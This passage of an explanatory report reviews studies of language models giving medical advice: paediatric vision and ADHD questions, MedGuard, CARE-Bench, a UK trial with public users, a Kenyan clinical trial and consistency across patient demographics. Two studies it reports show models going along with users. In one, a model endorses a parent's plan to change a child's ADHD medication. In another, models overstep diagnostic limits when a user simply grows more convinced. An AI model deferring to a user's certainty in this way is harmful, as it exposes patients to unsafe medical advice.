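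Newer models can do very well on questions about children overall and still fail on particular ones. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* about advice to parents on vision problems and ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), which can look alike in a child. The researchers screened ten families of models and had clinicians check the best four more closely: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. These four models recommended the right kind of care in 477 of 480 responses to standard questions and in 339 of 360 responses to more complex scenarios.

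The clinicians also found serious safety failures in 8 of the 480 responses to standard questions and 13 of the 360 responses to complex scenarios. One example is a model agreeing with a parent's plan to change a child's ADHD medication. All the failures on standard questions came from two groups of similar prompts, and all those in the complex scenarios came from two scenarios. A parent who asks one of those standard questions therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate of 1.7%. The study can't rank the four models by safety because the failures came from so few groups, and another set of questions might contain five such groups or none.

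### Notes and pictures as features

A language model can use facts that a conventional formula has no input for, such as a doctor's note that a patient takes blood thinners or, if the model accepts images, a photograph of a patient who looks grey. Extra facts never make the best possible prediction worse, but an actual model may use them badly. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, tested 11 language models on MedGuard, which has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about medicine. GPT-4 did best overall, but its accuracy dropped when the questions used everyday words instead of clinical ones, and when they were in Chinese. Misspellings and Spanish made no significant difference. GPT-4 is an old model, and later ones may well have closed these gaps, since the information was in the question.

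More often the decisive fact isn't in the text yet. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests advice to patients on how urgently to seek care, discusses a user who describes a symptom too vaguely. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is to get emergency help. If the user had only skipped a meal and recovered quickly, with no warning signs, brief advice on self-care might be enough. The first message can be identical in both cases, so even an ideal model can't tell them apart without asking. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

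### When members of the public supply the facts

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people provide the facts a model needs. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two written scenarios each, describing symptoms, medical history and daily life. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

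The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
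|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

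Information was lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in seven of these conversations, but never did in the other nine. The models also made errors. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

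Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those participants finally listed, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The study ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer ones would probably choose the right level of care more often when given the full scenario, and they might ask better questions, as a doctor does with a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether such improvements would help real users. No model can make up for a fact that the patient never noticed. The study may understate the problem of missing information, because participants had every symptom in writing. But people with real chest pain may describe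 it better than people who have only read about it. The scenarios also covered common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

Using another language model to play the patient is cheaper than testing with human participants. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. On this task, the simulated patients' results for each scenario also had no clear relation to those of the real participants. Developers who test only with simulated patients could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is ready for the public.

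Scripted conversations are better for isolating a single influence. *When conviction outpaces evidence* (2026) describes a test of three language models on conversations with adults who suspected that they had ADHD. In one version of each conversation, the user gradually supplied more clinical evidence. In the other, the user only became more convinced of the diagnosis. The models exceeded safe limits on diagnosis in 9.6% of responses in the first version and 22.2% in the second. Free text gives a model more facts, but it also conveys the user's certainty, which may have little to do with whether the user is ill.

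Trained staff should be better than the public at noticing and reporting what matters. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned the officers to use electronic records with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

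The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out a benefit. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so even a 45% reduction would mean about one fewer failure per 100 patients. The trial found no sign that the model caused harm. It can't show how the model would affect members of the public using it alone, because the clinical officers decided what to examine and could reject the model's advice.

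### Changing only the patient's group

A language model can have all the relevant facts and still change its answer because of one that should make no difference. MedGuard includes 100 questions that test for this by changing only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), half of them ask for the patient's risk of death and half for the cost of their care. A model passes a question if its answer stays the same in every version.

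In the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 had an average score of 0.11 for race, meaning that they passed only 11% of these questions, and no model scored above 0.3. The models did much better at avoiding offensive stereotypes, with an average above 0.6. Training a model not to insult a group evidently doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the group when it estimates a risk.

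The published version of the study, in *Communications Medicine* (2026), covers 16 models. UVA Research News reports the same average of 0.11 for race, with no model above 0.5. It also reports that instructions to behave safely improved benchmark scores only slightly and inconsistently. Newer and larger models generally had better overall scores, but the overall score combines ten aspects, so this is weak evidence that newer models treat groups more equally.

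The score of 0.11 measures how often answers changed, but not by how much or in whose favour. Suppose a model rates mortality risk on a scale from "very low" to "very high". It gives its usual answer to 70% of a question's versions, an answer one step higher to 15% and one step lower to 15%, regardless of the patient's group. All the answers will match only about 12% of the time if the question has six versions, compared with just over half the time if it has two. A model could therefore get a very low score on race without rating any group as sicker on average, and part of the gap between its scores for race and sex could come from the number of versions.

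To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure the average change in predicted risk when only race changes, and compare it with the change after an irrelevant edit, such as a different street name. UVA Research News reports that changing a patient's background raised the estimated risk in some cases and lowered it in others, which suggests that at least some of the inconsistency has no single direction. That is still bad for patients. A developer could reduce it by averaging the answers to several versions of the same note, but this would not remove a consistent bias against one group.

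A model could fail the questions about cost by accurately predicting the gap in spending that Obermeyer and colleagues found between equally ill Black and White patients. In the questions about mortality, sex can be a legitimate reason to change the estimated risk of death, so a perfectly consistent answer is not always the most accurate.

Better training could in principle remove inconsistency across racial groups because, unlike the problems of the missing birthday and the unreported symptom, it doesn't come from a lack of information. A hospital could also delete any mention of race before giving the model a note, which would guarantee a perfect score on the race questions because all the versions would be identical. Real notes are harder to clean, since a patient's name, language or neighbourhood can also suggest their race, and some of those details, such as the need for an interpreter,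 may matter for the patient's care.
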